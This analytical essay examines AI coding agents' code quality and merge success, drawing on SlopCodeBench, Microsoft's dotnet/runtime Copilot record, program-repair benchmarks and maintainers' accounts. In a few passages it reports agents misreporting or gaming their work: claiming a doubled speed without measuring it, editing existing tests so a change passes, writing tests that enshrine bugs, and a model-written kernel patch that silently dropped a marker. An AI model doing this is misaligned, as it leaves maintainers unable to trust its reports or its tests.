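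In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start, the other languages are harder to add. The descriptions specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the design. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each checkpoint in a new session with the code but without the earlier conversation.

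Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match a list of known wasteful patterns. Erosion is about whether the program's complexity piles up in a few large functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and so goes up with every branch and loop. Each function gets a mass:

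mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines, with a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and four functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines, with a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each. Its erosion is 160 out of 240, or 0.67. Splitting the big function into four more small ones like the others would reduce erosion to 0. The sharp cut-off at 10 makes the measure crude for a small program, where one function just above 10 can change it a lot.

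Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, where solving one required the program to still pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to keep adding command-line options to a program, and it gave each of seven options its own near-identical pair of branches in the main function. It never extracted a helper function, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

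For comparison, they measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby code to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because established projects have reviewers who send bad code back. Nobody reviewed the agents' code between checkpoints, and the standard prompt was only for a working solution. But the comparison describes fairly well what happens when people let an agent keep building on its own work without reading it.

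Newer models have improved on one measure more than the other. The leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, is the work of the same project, which the data company Snorkel AI helps to fund. In late November 2026 it included these runs:

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
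| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Human projects (average) | | | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is slightly less verbose than the human average. No model in the original study came close to that without special prompting. Erosion has barely changed since GPT-5.5. More effort reduces erosion but costs roughly three to four times as much, and Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints at the higher setting. The best run solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5.

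The solve rate is so low partly because mistakes carry forward. One bug at the second checkpoint can make all the later ones fail, even if the new code is fine. GPT-6 Astra gets 31.6% if only the tests for the current checkpoint count, and 69.4% on the core tests, which cover what the description states explicitly. So the agents mostly build what the description asks for and miss the cases it doesn't state, much as they do in FrontierCode.

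### Why models miss these requirements

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on tests, a duplicate helper function or a stray edit doesn't lower it. Extra code that guards against unlikely inputs might even raise it, since the model doesn't have access to the test inputs. This would explain much of what maintainers complain about, but it is an inference. Testing it properly would require training two copies of the same model, one on test results and the other on maintainers' judgements, and comparing their patches.

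The indirect evidence on whether training for results produces bloat is mixed. Kimi K3 had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and Cognition gave it more to make SWE-2. SWE-2 scores 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0. So more reinforcement learning can raise a score that includes scope and style, although some of the gain may come from patches that work more often. Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models leave less unneeded code on DeepSWE, which is evidence against the idea that training for results must produce bloat.

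Models from different companies also write different kinds of excess code. In a blog post comparing two models from early 2026, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code until it sprawled, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Both ended up with oversized functions that did everything. Each company's training choices probably contribute to these differences, since rewarding test results alone would be expected to produce more similar problems.

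Agents may also miss these requirements because they lack the project's history. The maintainers of jsonschema may know that they will want to redirect warnings one day, and the reasons behind a convention are often in old review comments or someone's memory. An agent mostly works from the files as they are now. Specific Labs stresses this about the private codebases in Real-SWE, where every company has its own rules and a model can't have seen the code on the public internet. Human newcomers also lack this history, but they sometimes ask about it.

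Missing history can't explain the duplicated code in SlopCodeBench, where the agent wrote every line of the project and had no earlier developers' conventions to learn. The agent does lose the earlier conversation, so it may no longer know why it chose a design. But the seven near-identical pairs of branches were visible in the file each time it came back to add another.

Requests for code are also often short, and the agent has to guess whatever they leave out. FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately brief, about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition contrasts them with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, which asks for a faster version of part of a graph library. That task's description lists the features to leave out, describes how the hidden tests compare results, and sets the required speed-up at 5,000 times. Models have become very good at following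 such detailed specifications, but colleagues rarely write requests that way.

If short requests were the main cause, longer ones should fix the problem, and METR suspects that better prompting could remove much of the gap it found. Orlanski and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving three models a prompt that listed wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid. In GPT-5.5's code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, about level with the human average. This strongly supports METR's view as far as tidiness goes.

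The same prompt cut the share of checkpoints GPT-5.5 solved from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex lost nothing, so the trade-off may depend on the model, though GPT-5.5's drop amounts to only 11 of 196 checkpoints. A different prompt, which made the agent write a plan before any code, improved quality less and reduced correctness more. With either prompt, the code started out better but generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of patterns finished with cleaner code than it began with.

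A general prompt also can't cover requirements specific to one change. FrontierCode's agents already receive the project's rules on tests, formatting and style, and Opus 4.8 still split the warning between two streams. An extra sentence in the request asking for each warning to go through a single call would very likely have prevented this. But a maintainer would have to predict the mistake to write that sentence, which means doing part of the review before the code exists.

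## Why one-line fixes often succeed

Whoever reports a small bug has usually done part of the work by describing what the code should do. A complaint about an invoice total, for example, is easy to turn into a test. The agent can check that the test fails before its edit and passes afterward. If the first attempt is wrong, the agent can use the new error to guide the second.

A one-line edit also leaves the agent little to decide. To change `len(items)-1` to `len(items)`, it doesn't have to name anything, pick a file or design an interface, because those choices were made when the original line was written. In the jsonschema task, by contrast, the agent had to choose how to print warnings that ran over several lines, and it failed on that choice.

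A maintainer can read a one-line change in about a minute. The diff shows the old line directly above the new one, so the maintainer can often tell whether the change is right without running anything. They can also correct a nearly right line immediately, whereas a nearly right change of 400 lines may go back to its author.

The line count itself doesn't make these fixes succeed. Raising `maxItems` from 50 to 500 is also a one-line edit, but no test can check whether 500 is the right limit, because that depends on the printed form and what the shop's owner wants. The off-by-one error would also be harder to fix if the customer had written only that "the invoices are wrong", since the agent would have to guess the problem.

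### Microsoft's experiment in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft has published a detailed record of an agent's work on dotnet/runtime, the core of the .NET platform, which runs programs written in C#. The project has about 14 million lines, and its maintainers began using Copilot Coding Agent, GitHub's cloud-based agent, on the day it came out in May 2025. The agent starts only when a maintainer assigns it an issue or types a request, and then works unattended until it has a pull request ready for review.

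By 22 March 2026, 70 engineers had asked for 878 pull requests this way. Maintainers had merged 535 of them, closed 253 and left 90 open. Microsoft's success rate is the share of merged pull requests among those merged or closed, which is 535 out of 788, or 67.9%. If maintainers closed all 90 open ones, the rate would fall to 60.9%, and if they merged them all, it would rise to 71.2%. People added their own commits to about half of these pull requests, so the merged code isn't always the agent's alone.

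The maintainers chose every task, which pushes the figure in both directions. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who wrote the account, describes skimming old issues one Saturday in October 2025 for those with a clear problem, a manageable scope and a fix he thought the agent could make. He assigned more than 20 in an hour. The team was also cautious about giving the agent C++ code, or code for Windows and macOS, which it couldn't run on its Linux machine. The agent would probably do worse on a random sample of the project's issues.

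But engineers also used the agent to try ideas they weren't sure they wanted. Toub had a language model sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason. It classed 112 as drafts that expired after 30 days without a review and only 41 as wrong approaches. Leaving out closures that weren't the agent's fault, Microsoft calculates that 13% of pull requests failed because of the agent's work. That figure is probably too low, because nobody knows how good the expired drafts were, and engineers may have let some expire because they looked unpromising.

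Microsoft employees had 87.1% of their own pull requests merged, compared with 79.7% for outside contributors. The gap is a poor measure of skill, because people keep the harder work for themselves and seldom open a pull request for a failed experiment.

Bug fixes were the largest group, with 317 pull requests, and 69.4% of them succeeded, close to the overall rate. Removing obsolete code had the highest success rate, at 84.7%, and performance work had the lowest among the named types, at 54.5%. Being a bug fix doesn't by itself make a pull request more likely to succeed, because the group includes vague and complicated bugs. Across all types, pull requests that changed one to ten lines succeeded 80% of the time.

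In the first weeks, the agent couldn't test its own changes because its sandbox blocked downloads that the build needs and nobody had written down how to build the project. The success rate was 38.1% before the first improvements to this set-up and 69% afterwards. Microsoft concludes that preparation matters more than the model. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the early figure covers at most the 24 pull requests of May 2025, and over the next ten months the models improved and the maintainers got better at picking tasks. But an agent that can't run tests loses one of the main advantages of working on a small bug.

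Maintainers later reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged changes, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of everyone else's. A mistake leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and considers it serious, and an incomplete fix usually stays in place while somebody adds the missing part. Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in a good result, though the pull requests are public and the account describes many failures.

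### Finding the line and writing it

A one-line fix can take a day if nobody knows which line to change. One of the issues Toub assigned at the party was a subtle bug in one of .NET's engines for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. The bug involved empty groups and line breaks. Toub didn't know this part of the code well and expected to need hours, perhaps a day, to find the cause himself. The agent found it and changed one line, with tests (PR 120622). The review took five minutes because the fix was obvious once the cause was known.

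In another fix from the same day (PR 120619), Toub had done most of the diagnosis himself. A method called `GetPath` sometimes failed when several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) used the same JSON object. Faults like this are hard to trace because the program may run correctly many times before it fails. Toub put his hypothesis about the cause and a rough idea of the fix into the request. The agent confirmed the hypothesis, wrote the fix and added a test. Toub spent about ten minutes on the review, mostly on two small clean-ups. Both cases count as merged bug fixes in Microsoft's statistics, though the agent did the hard part in only one of them.

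Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, reports that in August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, needed 18 boots to find a one-line fix with help from an AI tool. Testing a guess about the kernel can mean building it and restarting the machine, so almost all the time spent on such a bug goes to wrong guesses. Where a quick test reproduces the fault, an agent can make up for this by trying many guesses in a few minutes.

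### Single-line bugs in repair benchmarks

Researchers on automatic program repair usually tell the system which statements are faulty and measure only whether it can write the fix. Many use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that includes the developers' fixes and tests that expose each bug.

In *PRACREPAIR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a repair system on this benchmark with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The system records what the program does while the test fails, uses the model to generate questions and answers about the failure, and then uses it to write a patch. Among bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single line, the system repaired 57 of 80 (71%) in the older part of the benchmark and 57 of 78 (73%) in the newer part. Where the developers' fix involved several functions, it repaired only 27 of 136 (20%) in the older part and 18 of 210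 (9%) in the newer part.

A maintainer shouldn't expect 71% from an agent's first attempt, because the system could start over up to three times on each bug, with up to three rounds of corrections each time, and one correct patch was enough to count as a success. Cheng and colleagues judged correctness by comparing each patch with the developers' fix, by hand if the two differed. Over all 829 bugs, GPT-4o wrote a patch that passed the tests for 413 and a correct one for 333. For about one in five of the 413, the tests accepted a patch that was wrong.

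The single-line results also differ little between systems. On the older part, four repair systems, two of them tested with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, repaired between 51 and 57 of the 80 bugs. When Cheng and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, they repaired two more single-line bugs there, but eight more of the bugs that involve several functions. Some single-line bugs evidently stay hard even when the model is told which line is wrong.

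The right one-line replacement can depend on code elsewhere. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, a tool that processes JavaScript. The compiler maps the order in which statements can run, and for one type of block it used the label `UNCOND` (always continue here) instead of `ON_EX` (continue here after an error). The fix replaces one word, but the possible labels are listed in another file, so a model given only the faulty function is unlikely to choose the right one. The paper's system lets the model look up such definitions and search past fixes for similar bugs. With GPT-4, it repaired 146 of the 391 bugs in the older part of the benchmark, while GPT-4 alone repaired 85.

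Cheng and colleagues also tested the system when it had to find the faulty statement itself. With GPT-3.5, its repairs in the older part fell by about a quarter, from 139 to 105. The drop would probably be larger in practice, because the system still appears to start from the faulty function, which bug reports seldom name.

All these figures come from models that are now years out of date, and they may also be too high. Defects4J dates from 2014 and its projects are open source, so the models' training data probably included some of the fixes. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues also used two small sets of newer bugs, with fixes from after October 2021 and after March 2023. Their system again did better than its rivals. This helps rank the systems, but it doesn't show how much of a Defects4J score comes from memorized fixes. One of the models they ran on the newer bugs, DeepSeek-V3,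 came out in December 2024, so its training data could have included those fixes too.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2023 and 2024. The best one repaired about 45% of the bugs in students' short class programs, but under 6% of 106 bugs in real C and C++ projects. All of these bugs were confined to one function. In a student's small program, that function can contain most of the information needed to fix the bug, which may explain much of the difference. Today's agents can open a project's other files, so the gap should now be much smaller.

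### Maintainers' accounts of small AI fixes

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. In 2025 Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-assisted tools. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* quotes Stenberg describing them as mostly smaller bugs. Stenberg had already merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many reports left to read. By May 2026, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, AI-assisted tools had led to 200 to 300 merged fixes in eight to ten months.

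Rogers supplied reports, so the curl developers still had to decide what to do about each one. Stenberg has written that AI analysers can often offer a patch as well, though usually not a complete one. Sometimes no fix is worth making. The Swedish electronics site etn.se mentions that one of the reports concerned login code so old that nobody used it any more. A maintainer might sensibly delete such code rather than apply a correct one-line fix.

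Linus Torvalds became more welcoming of AI-assisted fixes to the Linux kernel during 2026. Earlier in the year, he was annoyed that developers used AI to find faults and then left the fixing to others. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel* reports that a week later he objected to the fixes as well. Many were minor and arrived late in the release cycle, when he wants only repairs for things that have recently broken. A short, correct fix can therefore still come at the wrong time. By November he was welcoming the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel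 that runs small programs loaded by users.

Others in the same project have had the opposite experience. Also in November, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that a reviewer had quit that role because of the volume of poor AI patches. Five minutes is a short review for one fix, but a reviewer who receives dozens of patches from strangers has to spend that time on the bad ones too. Kernel developers had worried about this a year earlier. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes one who expected contributors who couldn't explain their own patches and would just pass his questions on to the tool.

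Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, has banned AI-generated clean-ups and fixes from drivers/staging, except for security fixes that the sender has tested on the actual hardware. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* explains that this area contains easy tasks that teach new developers how the project works, so having an agent do them defeats the purpose. He says the tools are very good at spotting suspected security faults, but that at least a third of their results are wrong or harmful. In a reply to his own announcement, gregkh (2026) says it is very obvious when a newcomer has used a language model.

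In Firefox's security work, AI finds bugs and people write the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that version 150 fixed 271 security bugs found by Anthropic's model, and that over 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. The engineers asked AI for a patch for each bug, but according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*, they usually couldn't ship it and used it as a model for a patch written by a person. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes an earlier batch of bugs from Anthropic, for which Mozilla brought in several engineering teams in the first months of 2026 to confirm the findings and write the patches.

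Mozilla doesn't explain what was wrong with the AI patches, but its list of bugs gives some idea. One of them, about 20 years old, occurs when a function calls itself in the middle of its work. The inner call moves a table to a new place in memory, and the outer call keeps using the old place. A programmer could copy the entry first, look it up again afterwards or forbid the inner call. Each fix might take only a few lines, but they affect speed and the rest of the browser differently, so there can be a lot to decide even when the fix is short. The report also describes a crash or a memory error, from which the agent can learn that something is wrong but not what the code should do instead.

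### How a one-line fix goes wrong

Some short patches remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose an agent responds to the invoice complaint by adding the last price in the line that prints the invoice. The printed total is now right, and any test that checks the printed invoice passes. But `Total` is still wrong, and so are the receipts, which also use it. Microsoft's engineers found that vague bug reports lead to such fixes, because a report that something "doesn't work" describes only a symptom.

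The example that opens Cheng and colleagues' paper is also an off-by-one error. A Java library packs yes-or-no values into groups of eight, each of which makes up one byte. The variable `shift` counts down from 7 as the values go in. The code wrote the byte out when `shift` reached 0, which is after seven values, and another part of the library then stopped with the message "Unknown property 128". These are the changes the model tried:

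```java
header.write(cache & 0xFF);    // 1: trims the number being written
if (shift < 0)                 // 2: waits for the eighth value
if (length > 0 && shift < 7)   // 3: also corrects the last byte
```

The model made the first change when it had only the code and the error message. It mistook the number in the message for the problem, and the change has no effect on the failure. The second change corrects the actual mistake, but the program then fails with a different message because a later line, which writes any leftover values, still relies on the old count. The program passes all the tests only with both the second and third changes. A reviewer who saw only the second change would probably have found it convincing.

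A fix can also be correct but incomplete. In January 2026, a .NET developer reported that the code for decoding Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain text, wrongly returned an error about too little room when the input contained spaces. The report included an example that reproduced the fault and a remark about its source. The agent added the missing check and some tests, reviewers asked for a few more tests, and the maintainers merged it (PR 123223). Later the same developer noticed other variations of the problem and had to reopen the issue. The agent's lines were correct and stayed unchanged, but it hadn't looked for related cases. Cognition's thoroughness criteria would have penalised this omission.

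Sometimes the reported bug is intended behavior. Someone opened an issue in dotnet/runtime proposing that .NET reject patterns such as `^*`. `^` stands for the start of the text and `*` means "any number of times", so the combination makes little sense. The agent made a clean, minimal change in the right place, but had to edit existing tests to get them to pass (PR 120638). Toub saw from those tests that an earlier developer had allowed such patterns on purpose. He closed the pull request and the issue, and estimated that the agent had saved him several hours of investigation.

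When a small fix forces changes to old tests, a reviewer should find out why those tests are there. Microsoft warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that record a bug as the expected result, which makes a later, correct fix look like a mistake. Deciding whether the test or the fix is wrong takes knowledge of the project's history, which the diff doesn't contain.

Reading a short diff by eye is also less reliable than it seems. In 2025, kernel developer Sasha Levin presented a small patch, written entirely by a language model, that was already part of Linux 6.15. The patch replaced the one line that declared a lookup table, so that the table used the kernel's standard way of declaring such tables. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports Levin's view that models excel at small, well-defined tasks.

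Readers of the article soon noticed that the new line left out the marker `__read_mostly`, which had ended the old one. The marker is a performance hint that stores the table beside other data that rarely changes, and the kernel has a version of the new declaration that keeps it. Losing it does little harm here, and one reader thought it might even be an improvement. But the patch's description didn't mention the change, and both Levin, who wrote the standard table code, and the maintainer who accepted the patch missed it. The maintainer explained in the comments that he had assumed the code was Levin's own work, and that Levin wouldn't have removed the marker without mentioning it. He would have looked more closely if he had known that a model wrote it.

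## How success changes as the change grows

The agent had to get only one thing right in the invoice fix. If the shop instead wanted invoices in a second currency, the agent would have to decide where to store the currency, when to round, how the receipt printer should handle the currency, and what to name everything. A maintainer who objected to any of these choices could send the whole change back.

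A simple way to reason about this is to treat the decisions as independent. If a change needs n decisions, and the maintainer would accept each one with probability p, then

chance that the maintainer accepts the change = pⁿ

An agent that makes a bad choice once in fifty decisions (p = 0.98) would succeed at about 90% of changes with 5 decisions, but only about 36% of changes with 50. Small improvements in p also matter much more for large changes. Raising p to 0.99 increases the success rate by about 5 points for the 5-decision change (to 95%) and about 24 points for the 50-decision change (to 61%).

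The formula leaves open what counts as a decision. Lines are the easiest thing to count.

### Lines changed in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft sorted Copilot's pull requests in dotnet/runtime, where maintainers picked every task, by the number of lines they changed. The last column below, calculated from the success rates, gives the number of decisions that would produce each rate if p were 0.98.

| Lines changed | Merged or closed pull requests | Share merged | Implied decisions |
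|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 160 | 80.0% | 11 |
| 11–50 | 195 | 76.9% | 13 |
| 51–100 | 104 | 75.0% | 14 |
| 101–500 | 197 | 64.0% | 22 |
| 501–1,000 | 44 | 68.2% | 19 |
| Over 1,000 | 32 | 71.9% | 16 |

Success falls much more slowly with size than it would if every line were a separate decision. If a typical change in the smallest group has five lines, that group's 80% success rate implies about 95.6% per line. At that rate, a 30-line change would succeed 26% of the time and a 300-line change almost never, but 64% of changes between 101 and 500 lines succeeded. The implied number of decisions only doubles from the smallest group to the group with the lowest success rate, whatever value one assumes for p, the chance of getting each decision right.

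Eleven decisions also seems far too many for a change of at most ten lines. Some failures probably have nothing to do with size, since maintainers let drafts expire or decide that an issue isn't worth fixing. The table already leaves out 56 closed pull requests in which the agent changed no lines. A better formula would multiply pⁿ by a fixed chance that the maintainers want the change.

Maintainers merged 77.6% of changes of up to 100 lines and 65.6% of longer ones, a drop too large to be chance. The recovery among the largest changes is much less certain. The merge rate was 7.9 points higher for changes over 1,000 lines than for those of 101–500 lines, but this difference is smaller than its standard error because only 32 pull requests were over 1,000 lines.

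Line counts also mix the fix with its tests. About two thirds of the lines that Copilot added in merged pull requests were test code, compared with half in a sample of merged pull requests by people. A 100-line change could therefore be a 30-line fix with 70 lines of tests, and a maintainer would probably worry much more about the fix.

### One decision repeated many times

Microsoft's explanation for the shape of the curve is that changes of a few hundred lines often involve several interacting components, while the largest changes tend to be carefully scoped mechanical jobs. For example, a clean-up that Stephen Toub requested from his phone on a flight in January 2026 (PR 122953) changed 112 files, adding 316 lines and removing 2,404.

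The code contained many sections that the compiler includes only for certain versions of .NET. In simplified form, they looked like this:

```csharp
#if NET9_0_OR_GREATER
    FastVersion();
#else
    SlowVersion();
#endif
```

The project no longer supported any .NET Core version before 10, so this condition had become pointless. In files that only modern .NET uses, the agent could delete the condition and the slow version of the code. Files that also go into packages for the older .NET Framework still need the slow version, so there the agent had to use the simpler condition `#if NET`. Toub put the goal and both rules into his request.

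If each of the 112 files were a separate decision with p = 0.98, the whole change would succeed about 10% of the time. If the two rules were the only decisions, it would succeed 96% of the time. Treating the change as two decisions is much closer to what happened, because Toub had already decided how to handle each kind of file, and the agent mostly had to tell the two kinds apart.

It still made one mistake, searching only part of the repository and leaving a fair number of the old conditions in the tests. It found and fixed the rest only after Toub told it to search everything. A repeated edit therefore also requires deciding when to stop looking. Tests help little with that decision, because a leftover condition that is always true doesn't break anything.

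Other large changes also required few decisions for their size. On the same flight, Toub asked the agent to carry an optimisation over from one part of .NET's regular-expression code to another (PR 122959). The change added 306 lines of intricate low-level code but followed an existing design, and the maintainers merged it. The update from version 16 to 17 of Unicode, the standard list of the world's text characters, came to more than 5,000 lines. Much of that work was writing tools to update the data files and running code generators, which produced many of the lines.

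By contrast, the team closed a pull request for a single internal function (PR 120633) after more than 20 commits. The function computes a SHA-1 hash, a short fingerprint of data, and the issue proposed that it use BCrypt, the cryptography library built into Windows. The agent's first attempt was a tangle of `#if` conditions, and the agent needed several rounds of feedback to split the code into separate files for each platform. It couldn't test any of this work on Windows. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which needed a separate investigation. Toub attributes the failure to the architectural judgement the task required, such as foreseeing how a choice affects other platforms and program size.

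Success rates by type of task fit this explanation fairly well. The second column comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub projects. It counted only closed pull requests on which someone other than the creator had commented.

| Type of task | dotnet/runtime | GitHub sample |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and clean-up | 84.7% | |
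| Chores (routine upkeep) | | 84.0% |
| Tests | 75.6% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring (restructuring without new behaviour) | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Bug fixes | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| Documentation | 68.1% | 82.1% |
| New features | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| Performance | 54.5% | 55.4% |

Routine work ranks first in both columns and performance work ranks last. A speed-up may need only a few lines, but somebody has to judge whether it helps, on which machines, and what it makes worse elsewhere. Microsoft found that the agent could write complicated optimised code when an engineer specified exactly what to do. But it was poor at judging whether a change made anything faster, and sometimes claimed to have doubled the speed without measuring it.

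The columns differ by about 14 points on both tests and documentation, in opposite directions, so the type of task only roughly indicates how many judgements it involves. Pinna and colleagues point out that reviewers in some projects may also be more lenient with documentation. They found a wider gap between agents on bug fixes than between types of task. Maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's, a gap of 37 points, while the merge rates for chores and performance work differ by 29 points.

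### Change size across GitHub

Several research groups have looked at whether the size of a change affects its success in AIDev, the public collection of agents' pull requests that Pinna and colleagues also used. Its most studied part contains 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Because the groups mostly studied the same pull requests, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. The agents are also now well over a year old.

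*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that unmerged pull requests tended to be slightly larger than merged ones. If you pick one of each at random, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. The difference in the number of files is even smaller. Failed automatic checks distinguish the two groups better, and each additional failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

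Their regression also shows a very small effect of size, with 1,000 more lines going with about 0.3% lower odds of merging. The text of the paper gives roughly 1% per line, which can't be right, since a change of a few hundred lines would then have almost no chance of merging. The true effect is probably larger than the regression coefficient. The regression treats the step from 10 lines to 1,010 the same as the step from 50,000 to 51,000, so a few enormous pull requests can flatten the slope.

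Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, avoided this problem by using the logarithm of the number of lines, so that each doubling counts the same. They found that larger changes were less likely to merge, even after accounting for which agent wrote the change and whether anybody reviewed it. They present this as evidence that size adds to the burden of review, but they measured only whether the change merged. None of these studies measured how long larger changes take to review.

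The number of files seems to matter even less. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) analysed the 31,268 closed or merged pull requests and found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories changed. Each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, but commits are a poor measure of size because they also accumulate when a reviewer asks for corrections. The analysis didn't include the number of lines, so it doesn't contradict Nachuma and Zibran's result.

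These associations are weak partly because many pull requests fail for reasons that have little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 unmerged pull requests. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, and another 142 duplicated work in another pull request, which together make up about two thirds of the sample. Failed builds or tests accounted for another 99, while reviewers called only 19 changes incorrect and 15 incomplete. A few maintainers did object to size. One wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

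Bug fixes follow a similar pattern. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 unmerged fixes and found that the most common reasons were failing tests and an earlier pull request that had already solved the problem.

Among pull requests that reviewers did engage with, judgement is a more prominent reason for failure. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. Of the 30 that failed, 10 failed because of a disagreement about design, 7 because the solution was incomplete, and only 2 because of incorrect code or failing checks. The sample is small, and the researchers chose part of it deliberately, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

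Size has a clearer effect on merge conflicts. A conflict occurs when two people change the same lines and Git, the program that manages most repositories, can't combine the changes automatically. In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge 107,026 unmerged pull requests by agents, and about 28% had conflicts. They sorted the pull requests into ten groups by size. In the group with a median of 2 changed lines, 9.9% had conflicts, and at a median of 25 lines nearly 30% did. Between 46 and 185 lines the rate levelled off at 32–33%, and it was slightly lower for the largest changes.

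The sample contains no merged pull requests, so it can't show how often conflicts affect agents' work overall. Some of the conflicts must also come from waiting, because other people keep changing the code while a pull request sits untouched. A conflict therefore doesn't mean the agent chose badly, though somebody still has to resolve it. The conflict rate levels off well before the sizes at which dotnet/runtime's success rate drops most, so conflicts probably don't explain much of that drop.

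### Bugs that need edits in several places

A bug whose fix needs two or more separate hunks is harder to fix than a one-line bug because the agent has to find every place that needs to change and make the edits consistent. About 44% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 45% of the bugs in Defects4J have multi-hunk fixes.

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding agents 404 of these bugs, made up of the 372 multi-hunk bugs in Defects4J and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent received the bug report and could run the project's tests, and a repair counted as successful if no test failed afterwards. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 92.8% of the bugs, and Codex with GPT-5 repaired 87.4%. The two agents with smaller models repaired far fewer. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 43.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen Code repaired 27.0%.

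The researchers also sorted the bugs by how far apart the edits lie in the developers' fix.

| Location of the edits | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one function | 65 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| Within one file | 201 | 93.0% | 84.6% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Several files in one package | 72 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Files in different packages | 51 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 35.3% | 23.5% |
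| Scattered across the repository | 15 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

All four agents did worse on scattered edits than on edits within one function, but the decline isn't steady. Codex did better on bugs that spread over several packages than on those within a single file. The last row has only 15 bugs, and Claude Code and Codex differ there by two.

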